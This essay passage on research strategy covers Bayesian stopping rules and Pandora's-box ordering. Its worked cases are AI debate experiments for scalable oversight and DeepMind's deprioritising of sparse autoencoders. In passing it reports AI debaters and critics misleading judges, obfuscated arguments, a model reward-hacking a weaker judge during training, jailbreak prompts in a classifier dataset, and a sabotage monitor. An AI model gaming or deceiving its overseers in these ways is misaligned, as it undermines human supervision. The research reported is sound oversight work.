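Steinhardt counts an approach as ruled out only if there is a solid argument that it can't work. Losing motivation after a few failures doesn't count, and neither does a feeling that the approach looks unpromising. Such feelings may justify changing the estimate, but he finds that they rarely justify a large change and are much less reliable than an argument. When he feels pessimistic, he looks for a refutation, and if he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

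Becoming more confident in an approach after failing to refute it is reasonable if the attempt was likely to expose any fatal flaw. Suppose a day of trying to refute an approach exposes a fatal flaw in 60% of unsound approaches and never leads you to reject a sound one. Finding no flaw then raises the probability that the approach is sound from 0.3 to 0.52. If the search exposes a flaw in only 10% of unsound approaches, the probability rises to just 0.32.

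Steinhardt tries to refute his own ideas earlier and harder than other people he knows. He says this saves him so much time that he usually runs short of ideas before he runs short of time to implement them. The risk is that a clever researcher can talk themselves out of a good idea. If the day's search also seems to refute 10% of sound approaches, an approach that seems refuted still has about a 7% chance of being sound.

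The standard suits mathematics, where a counterexample can rule out a line of proof. In empirical work, proofs of impossibility are rare because no experiment covers every dataset, model and training method. The commenter who disagreed with Perez thought it might be impossible to show that an abstract idea in deep learning can't work. If researchers applied the standard literally, they could almost never rule out an empirical approach.

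A more practical standard is an argument based on something the researcher can measure. The researcher can identify what must be true for any implementation to succeed, then test it. The previous section's test of a sabotage monitor with handwritten summaries is an example, though a poor result would count against better summaries only for that monitor and that kind of sabotage. A researcher may also drop an approach because something else looks better, without claiming to have ruled the approach out.

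### AI debate: two early failures

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer is right. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Early experiments with human debaters found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, with supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. They were most accurate when they also saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

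One possible cause was that the arguments included no rebuttals. The team tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by adding counter-arguments and giving 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team concluded in the abstract that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format".

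A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which shared two researchers with the earlier studies, found that debate helped on questions from the same collection. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Most of the participants came from New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, so a team that had tried only GPT-4 would have reported a third failure.

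Michael and colleagues listed three differences that might explain why their debates helped and the earlier ones didn't: their debates had no length limit, judges could ask questions, and the story was hidden from judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story, but limited debates to exactly three rounds. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. Unlimited length and questions therefore seem unnecessary, so the hidden story is the most likely explanation of the three. Debaters have less to tell judges who can read the story themselves, and the first study had already found that quotations helped but arguments didn't.

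This is an inference across studies that also differed in other ways. The later studies compared debate with a possibly deceptive adviser, who was wrong half the time. That is an easier baseline to beat than the one in the 2022 studies, where judges read on their own without any arguments.

Khan and colleagues also succeeded with AI debaters where GPT-4 had failed a few months earlier. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and selected the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The result depends on a tool that confirms quotations are genuine, because a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story. The models had also been trained to be honest, so they may be worse at lying than a deceptive system.

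In late 2022, a researcher who started with the invented estimate of 0.3 should have lowered it no further than 0.26, even if they treated the two failures as independent. The studies shared a research group, a set of questions and judges who could read the story, so together they gave little more evidence than one failure. Trying more designs would have been slow, since Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from pilots to final results. Comparing the designs to find a likely cause was much quicker. However, this case is easy to tell because later attempts worked, and it doesn't show how often an approach that has failed twice deserves another try.

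Researchers also tried to find a fundamental flaw in debate. In human experiments on physics questions in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could say which step contained the mistake. A judge may be unable to tell such an *obfuscated argument* from a valid one. This is a serious objection to simple forms of debate, but it didn't rule out the approach. Theorists have since proposed a different protocol to reduce the problem, and Michael and colleagues saw little of it in their debates about stories.

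### Where the evidence on debate stood by late 2026

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives human biases as an important reason to doubt that debate will work in practice. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with 68 judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among sceptical judges, final accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this difference could have been due to chance.

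Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. The AI debaters were more capable but had no hidden text to quote from. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This suggests that debate can help without hidden text when judges know little about the subject. However, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. With roughly 100 judgments per experiment, that final gap could easily be chance, so the debate group's improvement is better evidence than its lead over consultancy.

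Results are less consistent when the judge is also a language model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But according to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when debaters had no extra information. In their own experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

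Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the cause of such mixed results. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked claims much less often when there was a critic.

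This explanation is more useful than a count of three successes and two failures, because a researcher can measure beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis, since five pairings can't separate it from general differences in ability. They don't claim it applies to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer.

Training a model through debate is a harder test, because the model can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near that level.

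In preliminary runs, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. It would have been a mistake to count this as a failure of debate, because the team identified the cause and stopped the critic from dominating by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining complicated errors. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues found that critics in their setup did learn to mislead the judge. By October 2026, there was fairly good evidence that debate can help human judges, at least compared with hearing one side. The evidence for automated judges depended heavily on the models and the rules.

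### Whether to publish failures

Steinhardt is much less in favour of publishing negative results than most people, unless the researcher has some insight into what caused the failure, in which case he says the results are already publishable. He is partly right. A bare report that one weak implementation failed should lower a reader's estimate of the approach's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.28, which is hardly worth the time spent reading. The report can also do harm if readers conclude that the whole approach has failed.

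Others argue that unpublished failures distort the record. Suppose 20 groups try an approach that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading success. There is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a positive result. If groups publish only their successes, readers will see one promising paper and none of the failures.

The best evidence of this distortion comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to the published literature. The regulator judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

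Unlike most machine learning experiments, a drug trial tests something close to the treatment doctors would prescribe, so a failed trial is strong evidence against the drug. The failure of one training method may be only weak evidence against similar methods. Steinhardt's view is therefore more persuasive for exploratory attempts than for careful tests of a specific method that other people already use.

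The early debate studies give each side some support. Both titles and the second study's conclusion made claims about debate that went beyond the designs tested, which is the mistake Steinhardt warns about. Parrish and colleagues did say in their first paper that the result might be specific to the setup, but they didn't know the cause when they published. They suspected the lack of counter-arguments, which turned out not to be enough to explain the result. The papers were still useful because they described their designs in enough detail for Michael and colleagues to compare them with their own. A rule against publishing before the cause is established might have blocked both papers.

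Publishing also lets readers combine failures that are weak evidence on their own. If ten groups each try one implementation, fail and don't publish, each will estimate 0.28. Someone who read all ten reports would estimate 0.13, and the attempts would probably be more independent than ten by the same person. To make this possible, the groups need to report what they tried, how carefully they tuned it and what they compared it with.

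Such a report doesn't have to be a full paper. If a short note takes one day to write and has a 10% chance of stopping another group from repeating exactly the same 20-day attempt, it saves two days of work on average.

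## When to stop, and when to return to an old approach

A researcher can have good reason to stop working on an approach long before ruling it out. The decision depends on how likely the approach is to work, what success would be worth, and what else the researcher could be doing.

### A stopping rule for one idea

Suppose an idea is either feasible or impossible. If it's feasible, work on it succeeds at a constant *success rate*, written μ (mu). A rate of 0.1 a week means roughly a one-in-ten chance of success each week, or ten weeks to succeed on average. If it's impossible, the researcher can work on it forever without finding out, because they only ever observe that they haven't succeeded yet.

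A researcher who starts with success probability p and works for t weeks without success should, by Bayes' rule, lower their belief that the idea is feasible to

b = p × e^(−μt) / (p × e^(−μt) + 1 − p)

Let success be worth V weeks of the researcher's time, and let each week of work cost c. The cost is 1 if the week would otherwise go to ordinary work, and higher if the researcher has something better to do. A short spell of work lasting d weeks succeeds with probability b × μ × d, so it gains b × μ × d × V on average and costs c × d. It's worth continuing as long as

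b × μ × V > c

Looking only one moment ahead gives the best plan here, though it is often a mistake in other problems. The belief can only fall as work continues without success, so if the next moment of work isn't worthwhile, no later moment will be.

With invented numbers, let the starting belief be 0.5, the success rate 0.1 a week, the reward 40 weeks and the cost 1 a week. The researcher should stop when the belief falls to 1/(0.1 × 40) = 0.25. In terms of odds, feasibility starts at 1 to 1 and has to fall to 1 to 3. The odds shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1t), so this takes 10 × ln 3, or about 11 weeks. If better alternatives raise the cost to 1.5 a week, the researcher should stop at a belief of 0.375, after about 5 weeks. In general, the stopping time is

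t = ln[(p/(1 − p)) × (μV/c − 1)] / μ

and the idea isn't worth starting if this is zero or negative.

A higher success rate can make the best stopping time earlier or later, because it makes each week of work more valuable but also makes a week without success stronger evidence against the approach. The researcher in the example should stop after 8 weeks if the rate is 0.3 a week, and shouldn't start if it is 0.05.

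When the researcher stops after 11 weeks, the idea still has a one-in-four chance of being feasible, which is far too high to rule it out by Steinhardt's standard. The researcher will also abandon a third of all feasible ideas, because that many take longer than 11 weeks. So dropping an idea that somebody else later gets to work isn't necessarily a mistake.

The rule stops too early if encouraging signs can appear before the final success, because the chance of seeing them is another reason to carry on. It also goes wrong if success is impossible in the first few weeks. A researcher who needs six weeks to build a dataset learns nothing from having no result in week five, and should start counting the weeks only once a result could appear.

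### When the alternative is to look for a new idea

The example assumed a value for a week of the researcher's time. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) derives that value from what the researcher would do after stopping, which is to search for another project. The optimal time to spend on a project is then shorter if new projects are quick to find or if feasible projects finish quickly. It is longer if the project had a better chance of success at the start, or if infeasible projects tend to fail visibly, because the absence of a clear failure is then weak evidence that the project is feasible. It is also longer for an impatient researcher, because a new project can produce results only after the search for it.

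A simplified version shows where some of these results come from. Suppose it takes w weeks on average to find each new idea, every idea has the same chance p of being feasible, and the researcher gives each one at most T weeks. An idea succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−μT)), and the average time per success is

1/μ + (w + (1 − p) × T) / (p × (1 − e^(−μT)))

Choosing T to make this as small as possible gives

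e^(μT) − 1 − μT = μ × w / (1 − p)

The table shows the best T, in weeks, for a success rate of 0.1 a week (all the inputs are invented).

| Chance that an idea is feasible | A new idea takes 1 week to find | A new idea takes 4 weeks to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 19.4 |

Someone who finds ideas four times as fast should give up on an idea in about half the time, because each extra week on the old idea delays a new one that is ready to start. This is true only if the new ideas are as good as the old ones. Steinhardt, who usually runs short of ideas before time, should persist longer than a colleague who has many ideas waiting.

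The chance of success matters little in the upper rows. McCardle and his co-authors found the same in their fuller model. Their INSEAD Knowledge article, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, says that the best stopping time hardly depends on this chance as long as it is below about 50%. They conclude that researchers need to know only how quickly they find new projects and how quickly they usually complete them. Looking these up in a log is much easier than guessing a success probability.

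This result differs from the first example, in which lowering the starting belief from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the stopping time from 11 weeks to 2.5, because the two assume different alternatives. In the first example, the value of spending a week on something else stays the same however poor the idea is. In the table, a low probability applies to the next idea too, so there is less to gain from moving on. A researcher who thinks this idea is worse than their usual ones should therefore drop it sooner, but if all their ideas are equally unlikely to work, that isn't much of a reason to stop earlier.

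### When failure suggests that the problem is hard

So far the researcher never goes back to an abandoned idea. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) shows when they should. In its model, there is one problem and an unlimited supply of approaches, each independently sound with the same probability. The researcher pays a fixed cost to think of a new approach, and can split their time between the approaches they already have. Work on a sound approach succeeds at a constant rate, which is higher for an easy problem than a hard one.

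If the agent knows how hard the problem is, they should give each approach the same amount of work, then move on to a new one and never return. In that case, the chance that an approach is sound depends only on how much work the agent has put into it. Failing on the second approach doesn't change the chance that the first is sound, and a third approach is as promising as the second was before the agent tried it. So if the agent was right to leave the first approach for a new one, they should still prefer a new one to the first.

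If the agent doesn't know how hard the problem is, a lack of success may mean that the approach is flawed or just that the problem takes a long time to solve. Failure with a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Even a sound approach usually takes a long time on a hard problem, so the first approach's failure is weaker evidence against it than it seemed. New approaches also look less attractive, since they would be slow too.

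In Wu's numerical example, an approach has a 0.75 chance of being sound and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of time on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. If the unit is a year, that means six months or a year on average. A new approach costs a tenth of the reward, and the discount rate is 1 (a reward a year away is worth about 37% of one today). The best plan is to

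- work on approach 1 until time 1.06
- work on approach 2 until time 2.12
- split the effort between both until time 2.25
- start approach 3.

By Bayes' rule, when the agent leaves approach 1, the chance that it is sound has fallen from 0.75 to 0.41, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 0.5 to 0.60. Once the agent has put as much work into approach 2, the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 0.69. The chance that approach 1 is sound has also risen slightly, to 0.43, even though the agent has done no more work on it.

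This leaves the expected success rate of approach 1 at about 0.52 (it falls slightly), because the approach is now more likely to be sound but would also take longer. The expected rate for a new approach falls more, from 1.05 to 0.98. The agent returns to approach 1 mainly because a new approach now looks less promising, and starting one is no longer worthwhile for the time being.

The return is also brief, at 0.13 years, or about seven weeks, divided between two approaches. With these numbers, an agent who never went back would be following nearly the right plan. More broadly, the amount of work each approach should get before the agent looks for another rises with every new approach. A researcher who has given two training methods a week each without success should consider whether a week was long enough.

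If hard problems are solvable, Wu's agent never stops thinking of new approaches. After enough failed work on the existing approaches, the agent becomes nearly sure that they are all flawed, and work on flawed approaches gives no information about how hard the problem is. The agent's belief that the problem is hard therefore moves back towards its initial level, and the agent becomes willing to try a new approach. If hard problems are impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying.

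This only weakly supports persistence in real research, because Wu's agent has no other problem to work on. A researcher who has another problem can switch to it when evidence suggests the current one is hard. The dependence between approaches also makes the best plan harder to find, because standard index rules, which score each idea separately, no longer apply.

Wu notes that in Carnehl and Schneider's model an agent may also return to a first idea because a deadline is approaching. Circumstances can change too, as when Khan and colleagues got AI debaters to work with a newer model a few months after GPT-4 had failed. SRBR's *When to Quit* (2004), an editorial for researchers who study biological rhythms, suggests telling yourself that "It's just a pause." It recommends keeping about five projects in mind, working on the top two or three, and regularly reconsidering their order, so that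 old ones can come back. This is a good habit if the researcher writes down what would justify a return, because otherwise a pause can be a way to avoid ever admitting that a project is over.

### How people decide in practice

Abandoned research is difficult to study because most of it leaves no public record. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) avoids this problem by using proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organisation that develops internet protocols. Researchers can see each decision to revise, publish or abandon these proposals. The paper fits a model of how quickly proposers learned whether their idea was publishable.

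By their estimates, 60% of proposals are good enough to publish, but only a third of the good ones survive review. If no bad proposals get through, 20% of all proposals succeed, and half of the abandoned ones were good.

This may not be as much premature quitting as it sounds. Even the optimal rule in the first example abandons a third of the feasible ideas, and with a higher cost of time it would abandon more. Models of this type also usually assume that people choose what is best for them given what they believe, so the estimates can't show whether the authors chose badly. The more useful result is that teams learned faster when they had experienced authors or when their proposals received more attention from the community. A team that learns faster spends less time on bad ideas and gives up fewer good ones, so it may be worth showing a doubtful idea to experienced colleagues early. In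 Boston University's *When to admit failure*, Simcoe rejects the view that people need to be very optimistic to work in research and development.

Other evidence suggests that people hold on too long. *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* (Long, 2018) describes an experiment by Long, Javad Nasiry and Yaozhong Wu in which participants managed an imaginary project in an online game. Some reviewed it at regular intervals and others had a limited number of reviews. Participants who reviewed the project more often took longer to abandon it. They were more likely to stop after its value dropped, and most likely to stop midway through.

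People can have good reason to abandon projects least often near the end, when little work remains and the reward is close. The effect of frequent reviews is harder to defend. It was observed in a game with much lower stakes than a research career, but it fits the stopping rule fairly well. When the only news is a lack of success, researchers can calculate the stopping date on the first day, and a weekly review only gives them another chance to talk themselves out of stopping then.

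The usual explanation for holding on to an approach is *sunk-cost bias*, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. Perignat and Fleming (2022) argue in *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, a viewpoint article for chemists, that scientists' optimism makes the bias worse and that being aware of it helps. In the stopping rule, past weeks affect the decision only by lowering the belief in the approach. Earlier work is a reason to continue only if it has shortened what remains. A researcher who has done nine weeks of a ten-week analysis has one week left, which is a good argument for finishing, but nine weeks of fruitless search for a proof may have brought the proof no closer.

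Some organisations try to avoid quitting too late by agreeing in advance on when to stop. Novartis' *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* recommends deciding before a project begins which "go/no go" experiment would end it. One team at the company knew that competitors were ahead in the same field, so its proposal set out how news about them would affect the project. The science hadn't failed, but the company shut the project down early once the competitors were clearly so far ahead that the reward had shrunk. According to *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, firms that drop projects during development also tend to run more projects, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward efficient abandonment. These firms may differ in other ways, but stopping a project is easier when there is another to move to.

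How bad each error is depends on the size of the reward. In the first example, the best plan gains 4.5 weeks on average. Stopping five weeks early reduces this to 3.8 and stopping five weeks late reduces it to 4.0, so neither matters much. Larger errors matter more, and continuing far too long can be worse than never starting. A researcher who never starts forgoes only the 4.5-week gain. One who is prepared to continue for 28 weeks also gains nothing on average, and one who is prepared to continue for 40 loses 5.3 weeks.

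If success is worth 400 weeks instead of 40, the best stopping time is about 37 weeks. Quitting 25 weeks early loses about 43 weeks of value, and quitting 25 weeks late loses about 8. Giving up too soon is therefore the greater danger with an exceptionally valuable idea, whereas with an ordinary one it is continuing indefinitely. But people tend to think their own ideas are exceptional, and a researcher who values success at 400 weeks when it is really worth 40 will work for 26 weeks too long.

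### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, announced that it was giving lower priority to *sparse autoencoders*, one of the field's most popular methods. As a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of components called *latents*, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept people could recognise.

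Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not directly check whether sparse autoencoders had found them. They reasoned that if the method would eventually support ambitious uses, it should already be useful for something. They looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and where they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage.

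The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The competing method was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property directly from the activations. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 messages and tested them on about 3,850 from different sources, with *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Some messages only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a classifier using a few latents to pick out the relevant concepts, while a linear probe might learn accidental patterns in the training data.

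Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data, where it ranked a harmful message above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A single latent couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 latents together fitted the training data well but did clearly worse on the new data.

Smith and colleagues then checked whether their implementation was poor. Their autoencoders had not been trained on real chat replies, so they trained new ones on chat data and also adapted the old ones. This closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders were discarding relevant information.

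The method did help the team find a flaw in their data. An early classifier relied heavily on a latent that seemed to detect question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless messages contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but not enough to change direction on its own. But other groups had reported failures at about the same time, including at removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler classifiers on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways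 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

The DeepMind team argued that no single failure meant much, but that a real breakthrough shouldn't be so hard to demonstrate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that sparse autoencoders are a breakthrough. They would beat simpler methods on half of the tasks people try if they are, but on only a tenth if they aren't. One failure lowers the chance that they are a breakthrough to 0.19, and four independent failures lower it to 0.04. The real failures were less independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and Kantamneni's.

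In terms of the stopping rule, the team mostly lowered its estimate of the reward. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring a model's unexplained behaviour, but they no longer expected them to transform the field, and that hope had been the best justification for investing so much. They also had other work to do, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They said they might return if there was significant progress on the method's main problems, or if they found an important and tractable direction.

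One commenter objected that the test was unfair. If you have clean labelled examples of a human concept, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts that the model uses, and the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the labels. The commenter suggested testing how well they predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. This is a strong objection to rejecting the whole approach because of this result, and Smith and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They wrote that they were no longer sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new data, and if it shouldn't, the failure is little evidence that their autoencoders were bad. The result is still evidence that sparse autoencoders weren't the best tool for a task that people want done.

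Another commenter argued that much of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people can't use a linear probe because nobody can collect labelled data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, it may be hard to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. The commenter had used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a classifier without any gender labels, though a simple method based on deleting words later did well on the same task. Someone replied by questioning whether such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The experiment on harmful intent can't settle this, because it had plenty of labels.

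In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls it an overcorrection that people now say sparse autoencoders don't work and imply that researchers should leave them. That is a fair complaint about anyone who treats lowering a method's priority as refuting it. Smith and colleagues had explicitly said that others should continue, preferably by studying the method's known flaws. In the same post on their takeaways, Kantamneni and Engels also think it reasonable for anyone with a promising direction to work on a more ambitious version.

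Later evidence has mostly supported the team's doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around the lack of known concepts by creating artificial data with features they had chosen. In the conference version, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its input fairly well while missing most of the features it is supposed to find. Artificial features may not resemble those in a language model, but a design that recovered most of them and then beat a linear probe on a practical task would give the team a good reason to reconsider.

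## Choosing among rival ideas

A researcher who abandons one approach often has several others that might solve the same problem. If any one of them would be enough, the work ends at the first success, so the researcher should start with the idea that has the highest success probability per unit of time, p/t.

To see why, take two independent ideas whose results show only at the end. The researcher goes on to the second only if the first fails, so starting with idea 1 is quicker on average if

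t1 + (1 − p1) × t2 < t2 + (1 − p2) × t1

which simplifies to

p1/t1 > p2/t2

Swapping neighbours extends this to longer lists, as it does for the parts of a project.

Suppose a researcher wants to stop a language model from flattering its users and has three ideas (the numbers here and in the later examples are invented). A new prompt would take 1 day and work with probability 0.2, cleaning the training data would take 4 days and work with probability 0.5, and a new training method would take 10 days and work with probability 0.7. Dividing each probability by the number of days gives 0.2, 0.125 and 0.07, so the prompt should be tried first, even though it will probably fail. Trying the ideas in descending order of these ratios until one works takes 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2 days on average. Starting with the idea most likely to work and ending with the least likely takes an average of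 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 11.35 days.

A high chance of success is a reason to try one of several rival ideas early, whereas if all parts of a project must succeed, it is a reason to leave a part until late.

Mechanics face a similar problem when they look for the fault in an engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked two experienced motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check the possible causes of five symptoms. The mechanics also estimated how long each check takes and how likely each cause is. For one symptom, a mechanic put a 30-minute check with a 10% chance of finding the fault ahead of a 15-minute check with a 53% chance. Sorting the checks by probability per minute cut the expected time for that symptom from 50 minutes to 32. Across all the symptoms, it cut the expected time by an average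 of 14%.

The saving is calculated from the mechanics' own estimates, since nobody timed any repairs. There would still be a saving if those estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5. Kalagnanam and Henrion concede that the mechanics may not have been trying to finish quickly, because a longer diagnosis can earn more money. One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other rejected it, preferring to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

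### Pandora's box

Rival ideas may differ in value as well as in their chances of success. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes this problem using Pandora, who faces closed boxes that each contain an unknown reward and cost something to open. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. A company developing two ways of making the same product is in this position, because it will use only one.

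Suppose Pandora already holds a reward of z, and a closed box contains V with probability p and nothing otherwise. Opening it costs c and improves her reward by V − z with probability p. She is indifferent between opening the box and stopping if

p × (V − z) = c, or z = V − c/p

This value of z is the box's *index*, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of index and stop once her best reward exceeds the index of every closed box. A box with a negative index isn't worth opening. If all the rewards are equal, this orders the boxes by p/c, the earlier rule with cost in place of time.

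Suppose a researcher has a safe idea and a long shot, and would use only the better result.

| | Chance of success | Worth | Cost | Expected gain if tried alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe idea | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Long shot | 0.1 | 60 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The long shot has the higher index, so it should go first. If it works, the researcher stops with 60. If it fails, the safe idea is still there and is worth 6 on average. The expected total is

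−2 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4

If the safe idea goes first and works, the long shot is still worth trying, because it would add 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3 on average. If the safe idea fails, the long shot is worth 4. The expected total is

−2 + 0.8 × (10 + 3) + 0.2 × 4 = 9.2

The safe idea can't end the search, so a researcher who starts with it always has to try both. Starting with the long shot gives a one-in-ten chance of skipping the safe idea and saving 2 units of effort. That is an average saving of 0.2, which is the whole difference between the two orders.

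In Weitzman's own example, the company should start with the technology that looks worse by every ordinary standard. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves the company either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has a higher average reward. With interest at 10% per period, the expected value is 56.3 if the company develops omega first and 55.9 if it develops alpha first, a difference of less than 1%.

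The index ignores how bad the bad outcomes are, because Pandora can discard them. She may therefore prefer to start with risky boxes even if she has no taste for risk. This depends on being able to open the others afterwards, and Weitzman points out that the rule can fail if she is allowed to open only some of the boxes. A researcher with time for only one of the two ideas in the table should choose the safe one, which gains 6 on average, compared with 4 for the risky one.

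Long shots also depend on the least reliable estimates. If the long shot's real chance of success is 0.01, trying it either first or second yields about 4.5 on average, compared with 6 for trying only the safe idea. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from trying it at all, rather than from the order. A researcher who sorts a long list by index should be especially suspicious of the top few, because ideas whose worth or chances they overestimated tend to end up there.

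You can also quickly find what a whole list is worth, using a method that Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, credit to Kleinberg and colleagues. You cap each reward at its index, then calculate the average of the best capped reward as if opening boxes were free. The long shot then counts as 40 with probability 0.1 and the safe idea as 7.5 with probability 0.8, so the pair is worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 7.5 = 9.4, as before.

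This shows how much one more idea would add. Suppose a third idea costs 4 and is worth 20 with probability 0.5, which gives it an index of 12. The three ideas together are then worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7.5) = 12.1. The new idea adds 2.7, so it is not worth spending more than that to come up with it. This is less than half of the 6 it would gain on its own, because the others might make it unnecessary.

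Beyhaghi and Cai also describe a version in which Pandora can inspect a box in stages, as a researcher does with a pilot followed by a full study. She gives each box an index for its current stage and always works next on the box with the highest index. Suppose the long shot's cost of 2 is split into 0.5 for a pilot and 1.5 for a full study. The idea passes the pilot with probability 0.2 and, if it passes, succeeds in the full study with probability 0.5. The overall chance of success is still 0.1, but the index rises from 40 to 52 because the pilot usually fails and the researcher then skips the full study.

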